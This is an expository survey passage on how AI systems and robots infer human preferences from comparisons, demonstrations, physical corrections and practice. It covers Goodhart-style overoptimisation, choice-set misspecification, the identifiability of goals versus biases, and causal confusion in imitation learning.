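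Spangher and colleagues compare this result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim for it. The comparison is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. The asymmetry is partly built into the design, because the articulated predictor can use only the written criteria, while the full predictor can also use whatever lies beyond them. Nobody asked readers which of the generated stories they preferred. Picking the best of about 20 texts also puts far less pressure on a measure than reinforcement learning, in which a model changes over many rounds to raise its score. The researchers left reinforcement learning to future work, so it is unknown whether the loss would grow during training.

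### Recovering principles from smaller sets of choices

In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, the constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tries to derive such a list from choices people have already made. A language model is given two responses and the one a person chose, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests how well each one predicts the recorded choices, and uses the best few as the constitution.

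The researchers tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of AI responses. On the annotators' original choices, GPT-4o did about as well when just asked for the better response as when following the recovered principles, because its default choices already generally matched the annotators'. The researchers then reversed every choice to make the test harder. From 65 reversed choices, the method wrote principles that let GPT-4o match 66% of new reversed choices, compared with 27% without the principles. With five times as much data, it matched 61% with the principles and 34% without them.

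This shows that a short list of principles can convey a preference that the judge does not share. But the reversed choices follow an unusually simple rule, which is to pick the worse response. Inverting GPT-4o's own judgements would have matched about 73% of the reversed choices, so the constitution lost some of the preference even in this simple case. Findeis and colleagues describe their constitutions as a lossy summary and say a trained reward model may be preferable when accuracy matters most. They also warn that several different constitutions may fit the same choices, and that a good fit doesn't prove the annotators followed those principles.

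In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a different method that gives a more direct comparison with the Spangher results. They studied seven datasets of choices between mostly AI-written responses. They trained a network to describe the difference between two responses using about four features from a list of 32, and had a language model name each feature, for example "uses emojis". Averaged across five datasets, the features captured 67% of a reward model's advantage over chance. The share ranged from 93% on Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on chatbot answers, to 30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers.

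These figures probably overstate how well the feature names alone could predict preferences, because the predictions used the numerical strength of each feature, and Movva and colleagues say that a short name rarely captures everything a feature responds to. The names still partly match the reasons people give. In one dataset, 60.4% of annotators' written explanations matched at least one of the features active in the pair being judged, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random. So explanations have some value as evidence, despite the experiments on swapped choices.

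A recovered principle can also describe the data accurately but fail as a general rule. In one dataset, stressing environmental sustainability lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points. This was probably because the questions had nothing to do with sustainability. Hostility to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A trainer who copied "avoid mentioning sustainability" into a rubric would penalise good answers to questions about pollution. Polanyi's pupil runs the same risk when learning from examples.

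A person can read a named feature and object to it. Voters on Chatbot Arena tended to mark down refusals, including refusals of harmful requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 of the pairs where this feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, with no measurable loss on other skills. Finding the same fault inside an ordinary reward model would be much harder.

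All of these studies used text, so they provide little evidence of how well criteria could capture a preferred half-smile or the right way to carry a cup. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar idea to image generation. A model that can read images writes a rubric to explain each choice between two pictures, and a separate check tests whether the rubric reproduces that choice. The method revises or discards rubrics that fail. This guards against invented explanations, but a choice that no rubric can explain may have no influence on the resulting criteria.

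### Does it help a model to reason in words?

A result in *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) appears to count against the Spangher findings. The paper introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The pairs were screened for factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes and large differences in length, so that a model would have to judge creativity, style and emotional effect. Four reward models that output only a score picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before deciding reached 81.8%. If putting the judgement into words helps that much, taste in writing may be less tacit than it seems.

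The 81.8% is the best single model's score in English. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two reasoning reward models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. The three average about 65% across both languages. One of the score-only models, at 62.6% in English, did as well as the second-best reasoning model. Another was built to assess mathematics, so it was poorly suited to judging poetry. Reasoning did not help general-purpose language models either. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 48.1% in English, below several models without special reasoning abilities, and Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy. Something about the best model's training probably matters more than its reasoning in words.

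The judgements behind the labels were also unusually easy to put into words. Eleven annotators trained for eight hours on a written rubric and then scored each text from 0 to 3. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better. This procedure favours qualities that the rubric names, whereas Reddit readers vote without a rubric.

The score-only models were existing reward models trained for other purposes, not on these annotators' choices, so their poor results show that a general reward model may predict literary preferences poorly. The full predictor in the Spangher study was trained on tens of thousands of votes on the same kind of story. A fair comparison of scores and reasoning would train both kinds of model on the same votes and test them on new stories. It would also check whether the written reasoning could guide a second judge that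 had never seen the votes. If it could not, the reasoning model would have learned a preference that its written reasoning did not convey.

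## How can a machine infer a preference from a choice?

A model trained on people's choices can predict some preferences that nobody has put into words. But to learn anything from a choice, it needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The usual assumption is that people pick better options more often than worse ones. The model can then compare several things the person might want and give more weight to those that would have made the actual choice likely.

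When the choices are courses of action, such as a driver's route, researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns more of a score called the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from observed behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes one reason for doing this from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wrote an early paper on the method. They say a reward is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior". Suppose an owner shows a household robot how to carry tea around a laptop. A robot that copies the route will fail when the laptop moves, but one that has learned a reward for keeping liquid away from electronics can plan a new route.

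### One formula for many signals

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a single formula can describe many of the signals people give to robots. They treat each signal as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. The probability of the choice is:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in the set, so the probabilities add up to 1. The symbols mean:

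- **C** is the set of options the person could have chosen, and **c** is the one they did choose.
- **ψ** (psi) is the grounding, which maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. A push or a sentence has no reward of its own, so the formula uses the reward of the behaviour it asks for. If an option could stand for several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.
- **r** is one hypothesis about what the person wants. It gives every behaviour a reward.
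- **β** (beta) is the person's rationality, meaning how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best.

The exp function makes the probability of choosing one option relative to another grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With β at 1, an option worth one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and an option worth two more units is about 7.4 times as likely.

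Jeon and colleagues justify the formula's shape with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best possible reward by a certain amount on average. Of the many patterns of choice that fit this description, the formula gives the one that assumes nothing else about the person. A larger shortfall means a lower β. This argument makes the formula a sensible default, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

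The signals differ in their options and in their grounding:

| Signal | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths shown | The path itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Switching off | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | Stopping on the spot, or finishing the planned path |
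| Sentence | Every instruction the person could have given | Any path that fits the instruction, all equally likely |

Only the comparison has options that everyone can see. For the other signals, the robot's designers have to decide what else the person could have done, and much of the information comes from that decision. Pressing the off button is informative because the owner could have let the robot carry on. A robot that never moves has obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water", but an owner who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. The formula accounts for this by comparing the instruction with the others the owner could have given.

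With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes:

P(A) = exp(β · r(A)) / [exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B))]

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It is the standard basis for training reward models on human comparisons. The probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding 10 to both does not change it. Doubling every reward and halving β does not change it either, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether a person has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has mild preferences and chooses carefully.

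### A worked example

Suppose the robot can carry a cup of tea by a short path over a laptop or by a long path around it. It has two hypotheses about its owner. On the speed hypothesis, the short path has a reward of 2 and the long path has a reward of 0. On the safety hypothesis, these rewards are reversed. The robot initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%, and β is 1.

The owner chooses the long path. The two hypotheses gave that choice very different probabilities:

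- If the owner values safety: e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88
- If the owner values speed: e⁰ / (e² + e⁰) = 1 / 8.39 ≈ 0.12

Bayes' rule says to multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability it gave to the choice, and then rescale so that the results add up to 1:

(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 88%

One choice has therefore raised the probability of the safety hypothesis from 50% to about 88%. If the owner chooses the long path again, the same calculation starts from 88% and gives about 98%. If the owner then chooses the short path once, the probability drops back to about 88%.

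These figures depend heavily on β. If β were 0.5, the first choice would raise the probability of the safety hypothesis to only 73%, and if β were 3, it would raise it to 99.8%. A designer who overestimates how carefully people choose will set β too high, and the robot will then give too much weight to a careless click.

The owner never had to mention the laptop or explain the choice, so this approach suits preferences that are hard to put into words. The same calculation can combine different signals. If the owner gives a demonstration and later a correction, the robot multiplies the probabilities of the two, using a separate β for each. This assumes that the signals are independent once the reward is known.

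That assumption fails when the owner can choose which signal to give. An owner who switches the robot off when a gentle push was possible has probably seen something that a push could not fix. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot near lava whose user could either correct it or turn it off. A robot that considered which signal the user had not chosen learned more from each intervention. However, when the simulated users picked a type of signal at random, this extra inference made the robot's estimates worse.

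### How much can one signal convey?

Information theory uses bits to measure how much a signal reduces uncertainty. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, so a comparison between two options conveys at most one bit. In the cup example, it conveys about half a bit on average because the owner sometimes picks the worse path.

A demonstration picks one path out of many. If there were 1,000 possible paths, it could convey at most log₂(1,000), or about ten bits, as much as ten perfect comparisons. It would reach that limit only if every path were equally likely beforehand and the demonstrator made no mistakes. A demonstration also can't convey more than there is to learn, so with only two hypotheses about the owner, even a perfect demonstration can convey at most one bit.

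The robot must also correctly identify the options available to the owner. If a stiff shoulder limits the owner to ten of the 1,000 paths, the demonstration conveys at most 3.3 bits. If the robot doesn't account for this limit, it will learn from the other 990 paths as if the owner had considered and rejected them.

Jeon and colleagues compared the two signals in simulated grid worlds, where the program could choose its next question. It learned most from demonstrations at first, but the gains soon levelled off. Comparisons were slower but eventually narrowed the possible rewards further. Using both combined the early speed of demonstrations with the precision of comparisons. Further demonstrations probably add little because many rewards lead to the same best path, whereas the program can design a comparison to distinguish between the remaining rewards. The simulation assumed error-free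 answers and did not account for the effort of giving them. A person can make many comparisons in the time it takes to steer a robot arm through one good demonstration, so comparisons may overtake demonstrations much earlier when measured by information gained per minute.

### Wrong options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In its opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one she noticed, although a cheaper, larger packet was on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

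The researchers then simulated people demonstrating paths across grids that contained lava and a goal. They varied which paths the person could choose from and which paths the robot thought were available. They measured the harm as regret, the true reward the robot lost by planning with the wrong set of options instead of the right one. Reaching the goal was worth a reward of 2.

In most cases the error did no harm, because the robot still chose an equally good path. When the person and the robot both had the best path on their lists, average regret was close to zero. The worst results came when each list contained paths that the other lacked and only the robot's list had the best path. Regret then averaged 2.06, and in one case it was 24.7.

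These disasters happened because the person's choice could be the worst path on the robot's list. For example, the person might have to choose between two long paths through lava and take the one with slightly less lava. If every other path on the robot's list is shorter and has less lava, the robot will conclude that the person likes long walks through lava, which is the opposite of the truth, even though the calculation is working as designed.

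Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a generous list of options, since this makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely. But in their peanut example, the robot went wrong because its list was too long. The same happened in another of their simulations, where the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot's list also included a path that avoided the lava altogether. The robot wrongly treated that path as rejected, with a regret of 0.67. Asking the person to compare two options avoids much of this trouble because the program chooses the options and shows them to the person, although the person may still not look at both properly.

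### Wrong models of human error

The parameter β allows for random mistakes but not for mistakes that lean in one direction. Applied to the stockings study with β at 1, the formula would treat the rightmost pair's lead of almost four to one over the leftmost as an extra 1.4 units of reward. Collecting more choices would make that estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still finishes late. A machine that assumes only random error cannot tell that the student underestimated the work. A machine that assumes the wrong bias may do worse. If it assumes that the student overvalues immediate pleasure, it could infer that the student enjoys writing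 late at night. Shah and colleagues joke that such a machine might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

The list of options can also distort the model of error. Suppose an owner doesn't care which way the robot goes, and the robot's list contains one short path and nine long ones that are almost identical. The formula predicts that the owner will choose a long path 90% of the time, but a real person would probably see only two options. Freedman and colleagues mention earlier work that corrects the formula for similar options.

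People also get better with practice. An owner who is still learning to steer a robot arm will produce clumsy paths that reflect the controls more than what the owner wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case mathematically, with a learner whose choices start out poor and improve over time. It proves that some methods can recover the learner's reward under certain assumptions about how the learner improves, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. This is at least a reason to be careful with a beginner's first demonstrations.

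### Missing features

The robot can only infer a preference that one of its hypotheses describes. Suppose the tea-carrying robot can measure a path's length but can't detect a laptop. It might then have only two hypotheses, that the owner likes short paths and that the owner likes long ones. After the owner chooses the long path twice, the robot assigns a 98% probability to the owner liking long paths, and it starts taking detours across an empty room. Freedman and colleagues distinguish this kind of error, where the true reward is missing from the robot's hypotheses, from errors about which options the person could choose from.

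This problem is especially serious for preferences that resist words. A designer who builds the features by hand has to think of them first, and may leave one out, as the car-design managers did with hood slope. A neural network can learn its own features from images or text, so nobody has to name them. But it may learn the wrong ones, and a few choices are rarely enough to tell which feature mattered. If every laptop in the examples is silver, the network could learn to avoid silver objects. Varying the examples helps, such as by adding a silver tray and a black laptop.

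### Can behaviour separate goals from biases?

A more basic difficulty would remain even if the robot had the right options and features and could predict everything the person would ever do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many combinations of reward and planner produce exactly the same behaviour.

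In fact, any reward at all can fit. For whatever reward the observer proposes, there is a planner that ignores it and simply does what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme explanations of this sort:

- The person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless.
- The person wants only to perform, at each moment, exactly the action they do perform.
- The person wants to avoid performing those actions, and fails every time.

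The choice formula contains a small version of the same problem. Reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves their product unchanged, so an owner who wants to protect the laptop and chooses well makes the same choices as one who wants to ruin it and reliably picks the wrong path. The robot infers that the owner wants to protect the laptop only because its designers assumed that β is positive.

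Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the explanation. The three extreme explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest. They argue that a sensible explanation is longer than these because it must describe human biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Reversing both the reward and the planner of a sensible explanation adds almost nothing to its length.

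The last step is a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that produces it might work by combining a person's real goals with their real biases. If so, the sensible explanation would be about as short as the extreme ones. A law that lists every event would also account for the physical world, yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

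This reply does not rule out the reversed explanation. In physics, two minus signs that cancel make no difference, because the predictions stay the same. But a robot that learns preferences keeps the reward and discards the planner, so that it can pursue the person's goals without repeating their mistakes. If it keeps the reversed reward, it will pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

Other researchers accept that behaviour alone is not enough and ask how little needs to be added. Shah and colleagues tried two additions. The first was to assume that people are close to rational, which rules out someone who always fails. The second was to let the machine learn people's biases from tasks where it already knew their goals, then apply what it learned to other tasks. With simulated people, learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network that learned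 them was also an inaccurate planner, and its planning errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. They concluded that machines would need both data and existing knowledge about human biases, at least for the foreseeable future. Better networks could reduce the planning errors, but the machine would still need one of the two additions.

A machine can also ask people what they want. A statement is behaviour too, so it counts as evidence only if the machine assumes that people usually mean what they say. Under that assumption, an owner who says "I should have gone around the laptop" seems to settle which choice was the mistake. The assumption is modest, but the experiments on mistaken explanations suggest that it is safer for broad goals than for detailed reasons.

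Examining how a decision was made might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds those cards. Her action is the same in both cases, but if Alice were a computer program, its code could show whether it had calculated the odds or read Bob's manner. If Alice were human, someone would first have to work out what her brain activity represents.

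People judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible way to get it. A machine can be given similar assumptions, so the result does not rule out learning from choices, but it does mean that more data will not correct a bad assumption. This matters most when the machine can influence the choices it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then treats their purchases as proof that they like the product.

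### Six signals compared

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested six signals under the same conditions in ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and highway driving. The signals were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. For each signal they generated a dataset based on about 10,000 short stretches of behaviour or types of situation, trained a reward model on it, and used that model to train a policy.

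Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally produced the best policies, though demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. Across the environments, other signals matched or beat ordinary comparisons. In three environments, some signals produced policies as good as expert policies trained on the true reward. In others, all the signals produced policies well short of that standard.

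The success of descriptions is not evidence that words work well, because the "descriptions" contained no language and no person took part. The software grouped similar combinations of situation and action, then gave each group its average true reward. To do the same, a person would have to put an accurate number on each of thousands of combinations of joint angles and speeds. The study also doesn't test whether a demonstration can convey ten bits, because the reward model learned from each demonstration only that it was better than a stretch of random behaviour, which in effect turned demonstrations into easy comparisons.

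The researchers also added errors to the signals. Reward models trained on descriptions lost the least agreement with the true reward, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more. Moderate errors sometimes improved the final policy, especially with corrections, perhaps because the errors kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences. With less data, every signal became less effective, but comparisons still worked relatively well.

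A reward model's agreement with the true reward was a poor guide to the quality of the policy it trained. For a simulated humanoid, reward models that agreed only weakly with the true reward still trained policies nearly as good as the experts. For a four-legged robot, reward models that agreed closely with the true reward trained disappointing policies. The articulability gap is based on accuracy in predicting people's choices, which may likewise be an imperfect guide to a predictor's usefulness in training.

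Combining signals had mixed results. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single signal for one running robot, but did no better than the average single signal for a walking robot. In a smaller preliminary experiment, corrections were the weakest signal, and every pair of signals without them beat either of its signals alone.

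## What can demonstrations and physical corrections convey?

A demonstration conveys many details that the demonstrator may never have thought to mention. Ai, Amin and colleagues note in *π0.7* (2026), a paper on a robot model of the same name, that the instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the robot should grasp the handle. It also leaves out how hard to pull, how quickly, and how much room to give anyone standing nearby. A person who opens the door once shows all of these details. Ai and colleagues say that some things, such as the look of a cleanly folded T-shirt, may be hard to express in language at all.

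Demonstrations contain a lot of detail. In *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an earlier model from the same company, Physical Intelligence, each robot has two six-jointed arms with grippers and receives new target positions 50 times a second. Each command has 14 numbers, so a ten-second demonstration contains 7,000. Most reflect the furniture, the robot's build or the demonstrator's habits, and nothing in the recording marks the few that reflect a preference. A recording also omits whatever the robot does not sense. These robots record camera images and the positions of their joints and grippers but do not measure force separately, so a model learning to tamp coffee has to infer how hard to press from how the arm moved.

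### Ways to show a robot what to do

In remote operation, a person moves a set of controls and the robot follows. This records exactly the commands the robot needs, but the operator has to control an unfamiliar body. A person can also hold the robot's arm and guide it through the task. This takes less practice, but the person's hands may block the cameras, and guiding two arms at once is awkward.

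Filming people as they work is much cheaper. Dyna Robotics (2026) reports that it trained a robot model on over a million hours of first-person video. But video doesn't record robot commands or forces, and a human hand can do things that a gripper can't. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its models become able to transfer skills from human video to robots as the models grow.

Experienced operators can also make mistakes on a robot with an unfamiliar body. Ai and colleagues had collected most of their laundry-folding recordings on small, light arms and none on a much larger, heavier pair. They asked ten operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience, to fold a shirt with the large arms for the first time. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time, so about a fifth of these demonstrations would have shown something the demonstrator did not want.

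The π0.7 model was trained without any recordings of the large arms folding anything, but it succeeded at folding with them 80% of the time. Operators of the small robot often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. With the large arms, the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits those arms better. It did best when a second model generated pictures of how the next stage should look on that robot. With enough varied recordings, a model can sometimes achieve the result people wanted using a different movement from the one they demonstrated.

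### Copying the actions

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to train a policy to imitate them, called behaviour cloning. For a robot, this means learning to predict the demonstrator's command from what the robot sensed at that moment. Current models predict a short sequence of commands at a time. For example, π0.7 predicts 50 commands and carries out 15 or 25 before predicting again.

Behavioural cloning trains a robot to predict what a demonstrator would do in each situation. Nobody has to define a goal or list the features that matter, so the method is attractive for preferences that are hard to put into words. One weakness is that errors build up. If the robot drifts a few centimetres from every recorded path, it faces a situation no demonstrator was in, so its next prediction is worse and it drifts further. A standard remedy, DAgger, is to let the robot act, ask an expert what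 they would have done in the situations it reached, and add the answers to the training data.

Demonstrations can also mislead a robot when people do the same task differently. Suppose half the demonstrators carry a cup to the left of a laptop and half carry it to the right. A network that predicts the average will carry it over the laptop. Modern robot models avoid this by learning the whole range of likely movements, but they can still imitate bad work along with good. Ai and colleagues therefore label each recording with details including its speed, any mistakes, and a quality score from 1 to 5. When the robot works alone, they set the score to 5.

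To test the labels, the researchers ranked recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed. They then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on the whole set, with and without labels. Adding the poorer recordings could make the model worse when it was trained without labels, but it kept improving when labels were included. Labels are useful for tacit standards because an annotator can give a fold a 5 without explaining what is good about it.

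### Copying the wrong cue

A network can predict a demonstrator's actions very well from something that did not cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when it sees the light. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so nothing prompts the network to brake for a pedestrian. A network trained with the dashboard covered has to learn to brake for the pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

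Testing the network on more recordings does not expose the mistake, because the false cue works there too. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game. One network received only the current scene, and a second also received the car's recent path. The second network was better at predicting the demonstrator's actions in new recordings. When the two drove, however, it covered only about half the distance the first did and averaged 6.5 collisions to the first's 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely.

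As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose hiding random sets of inputs during training, so that one network learns a separate policy for each set of cues it might rely on. They then find the right set by experiment, either asking the expert about situations where the policies disagree or letting the policies attempt the task and comparing their scores. In the driving example, someone could switch the brake light on by hand and see whether the expert brakes.

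*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these tests used simplified settings in which the researchers had planted the false cue. It focuses on one common error, in which a network that can see its own history learns to repeat its last action. *GABRIL* (2025) guides the network's attention with a record of where the demonstrator looked. Gaze is promising for our purposes because it gives evidence of which cue mattered to people who could not have named it.

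None of this has solved causal confusion, which *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls a persistent hazard of imitation. Its examples include recent robot models that base their actions on the camera angle and ignore the instruction. Each form of causal confusion has needed its own fix or a costly return to the expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another.

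Better models do make some of these errors less often. In the training data for π0.7, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so a model could learn where each object goes without using the instruction. When Ai and colleagues asked for dishes in the bin and rubbish in the tub, their earlier models struggled, while π0.7 followed the instruction much better.

### Inferring the goal

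A robot can also treat a demonstration as evidence of what the person was trying to achieve. It measures the demonstrated path on features such as length and distance from the laptop, then uses the choice formula from the previous section to find weights on those features that would make this path a likely choice. The robot then plans the path that scores best with those weights.

A robot that infers the goal of a demonstration is more likely to lose the style of the movement than one that copies it. If none of the features describes how smoothly the owner pours, the robot will ignore smoothness when it plans a pour.

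Learning a goal doesn't rule out false cues either. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which reward models were trained on comparisons between paths. Even with large numbers of comparisons, the models relied on features that merely accompanied the ones that mattered.

The inference also depends on whether the person was teaching or just doing the task. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of a demonstrator who chooses actions that help an observer identify the goal. In two experiments, people who were teaching changed their behaviour in the ways the model predicted. An owner who normally carries tea just past the laptop might, when teaching, swing the cup well clear of it and pause.

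A robot that copies this demonstration will repeat the exaggerated detour every day, while one that infers a goal from it may overestimate how much distance the owner wants but will at least learn that the laptop matters. Ho and colleagues found that even standard inference methods, which assume the person is simply doing the task, learned better from people who were deliberately teaching.

A robot could learn more from demonstrations if it could recognize when a person is teaching it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations can convey which parts of an action are essential, if both teacher and learner treat the action as communication. A pause conveys nothing about the task if the owner was only waiting for a door to open. Anyone collecting demonstrations should therefore tell people whether to teach or to work normally, and record which they did. If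 the robot will only copy the demonstrations, working normally is probably better.

### Pushing the arm

When a robot has nearly everything right, repeating the whole task to fix one detail wastes effort. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that carries a mug too high above a table. The owner pushes the arm down because the mug would break if it fell. Many robots give way to a push and then return to their original path, so the owner has to keep pushing. Bajcsy and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence that the robot's objective is wrong, and update the objective during the task.

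The robot first estimates the path that the person wanted:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H

Here ξ_R is the robot's planned path, U_H is the push, and ξ_H is the planned path after the push has bent it. A⁻¹ spreads the bend smoothly along the path, so that a push at one moment does not produce a sudden kink, and μ sets the size of the bend. The robot then compares the two paths and changes its objective:

new θ = old θ + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

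Φ adds up each feature, such as height above the table, along a path. θ holds the weight the robot gives each feature, and α sets how much one push can change the weights. Bajcsy and colleagues derive this rule from a version of the choice formula. To make it fast enough to use during a task, they keep only the most likely set of weights.

Suppose the planned path has a total of 40 for height, the bent path has 30, and α is 0.1. If the weight on height starts at 0, it becomes 0 + 0.1 × (30 − 40) = −1. The robot then penalizes height and replans the rest of its route closer to the table. If the owner pushes again and lowers the total from 30 to 25, the weight becomes −1.5.

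The rule responds to everything the push changed, including what the owner did not intend to change. If pushing the mug down also brought it closer to a laptop, the robot would learn that the owner likes it there. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to reduce this unintended learning.

In the 2017 study, ten people with technical backgrounds corrected an arm that was carrying a cup. The arm tilted the cup, held it too high or took it over a laptop. Each person tried every task twice with the learning robot and twice with a robot that gave way and then returned to its plan. With the learning robot, people pushed for significantly less time and with less total effort, and the cup's path was closer to the intended one. Their ratings on a seven-point scale were:

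| | Learning robot | Robot that returned to its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| Needed little correction | 5.1 | 1.25 |
| Worked with me | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Easy to anticipate | 4.7 | 4.9 |

The two robots did not differ significantly in how easy they were to anticipate. One participant wrote that the learning robot "seemed to quickly figure out what I cared about", while another thought a hard push sometimes put it into a different mode.

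These results show that a push can transmit a preference, but not that it can reveal one the person could not have stated. The researchers chose the correct behaviour themselves and showed it to participants beforehand so they could measure success. The robot also had only two features to consider in each task, its speed and the one that needed fixing. With 50 features, a single push would fit many explanations. Bajcsy and colleagues add that preferences about the timing of a movement would need a different method, although a full demonstration records timing well.

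### Adding the robot's own practice

A model that only imitates can at best match its demonstrators, as Amin and colleagues point out. Their π∗0.6 model therefore combines demonstrations with corrections and practice. It starts from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots. The researchers then train it on demonstrations of one particular task and repeat the following steps:

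1. The robot attempts the task many times, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain before the task is complete, with a large penalty for attempts that fail.
3. The researchers use these predictions to mark each action as better or worse than expected. They mark every human correction as good. The policy then trains on all the data, including the failures, with the marks attached.

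When the robot works alone, its input includes the "good" mark. The main results were:

| Task | Practice data | Success rate | Completed tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts in each of two rounds, no corrections | Over 90% | Up 50% |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 unaided attempts, 287 with corrections | Below 90% on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items | More than doubled |
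| Making espresso | 414 unaided attempts, 429 with corrections | Over 90% | More than doubled |
| Assembling boxes | 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | About 90% for folding and for labelling | Doubled |

Practice also cut failures on the espresso and varied-laundry tasks roughly in half. In one trial, the robot made espresso for 13 hours.

Corrections alone would probably not have achieved this. Amin and colleagues explain that taking over from the robot disrupts the task, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that an operator can't easily fix something as subtle as overall speed. On the T-shirt task, the robot became almost as fast as the expert demonstrators, which made it hard to step in usefully. Corrections were better suited to large mistakes and to showing the robot how to recover.

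Practice is the weakest of the three signals for preferences that are hard to put into words. Raters judge each attempt on several measures of quality, but the researchers reduce these to a single success label, which conveys at most one bit about the whole attempt. The rest of the reward depends on speed. If an operator folded shirts with particular care, practice rewards that care only where it affects success or speed. In another test, the researchers required the shirt's collar to face up, and after two rounds of 600 attempts the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Practice corrected this specific fault impressively well, but the collar requirement is very easy to state in words.

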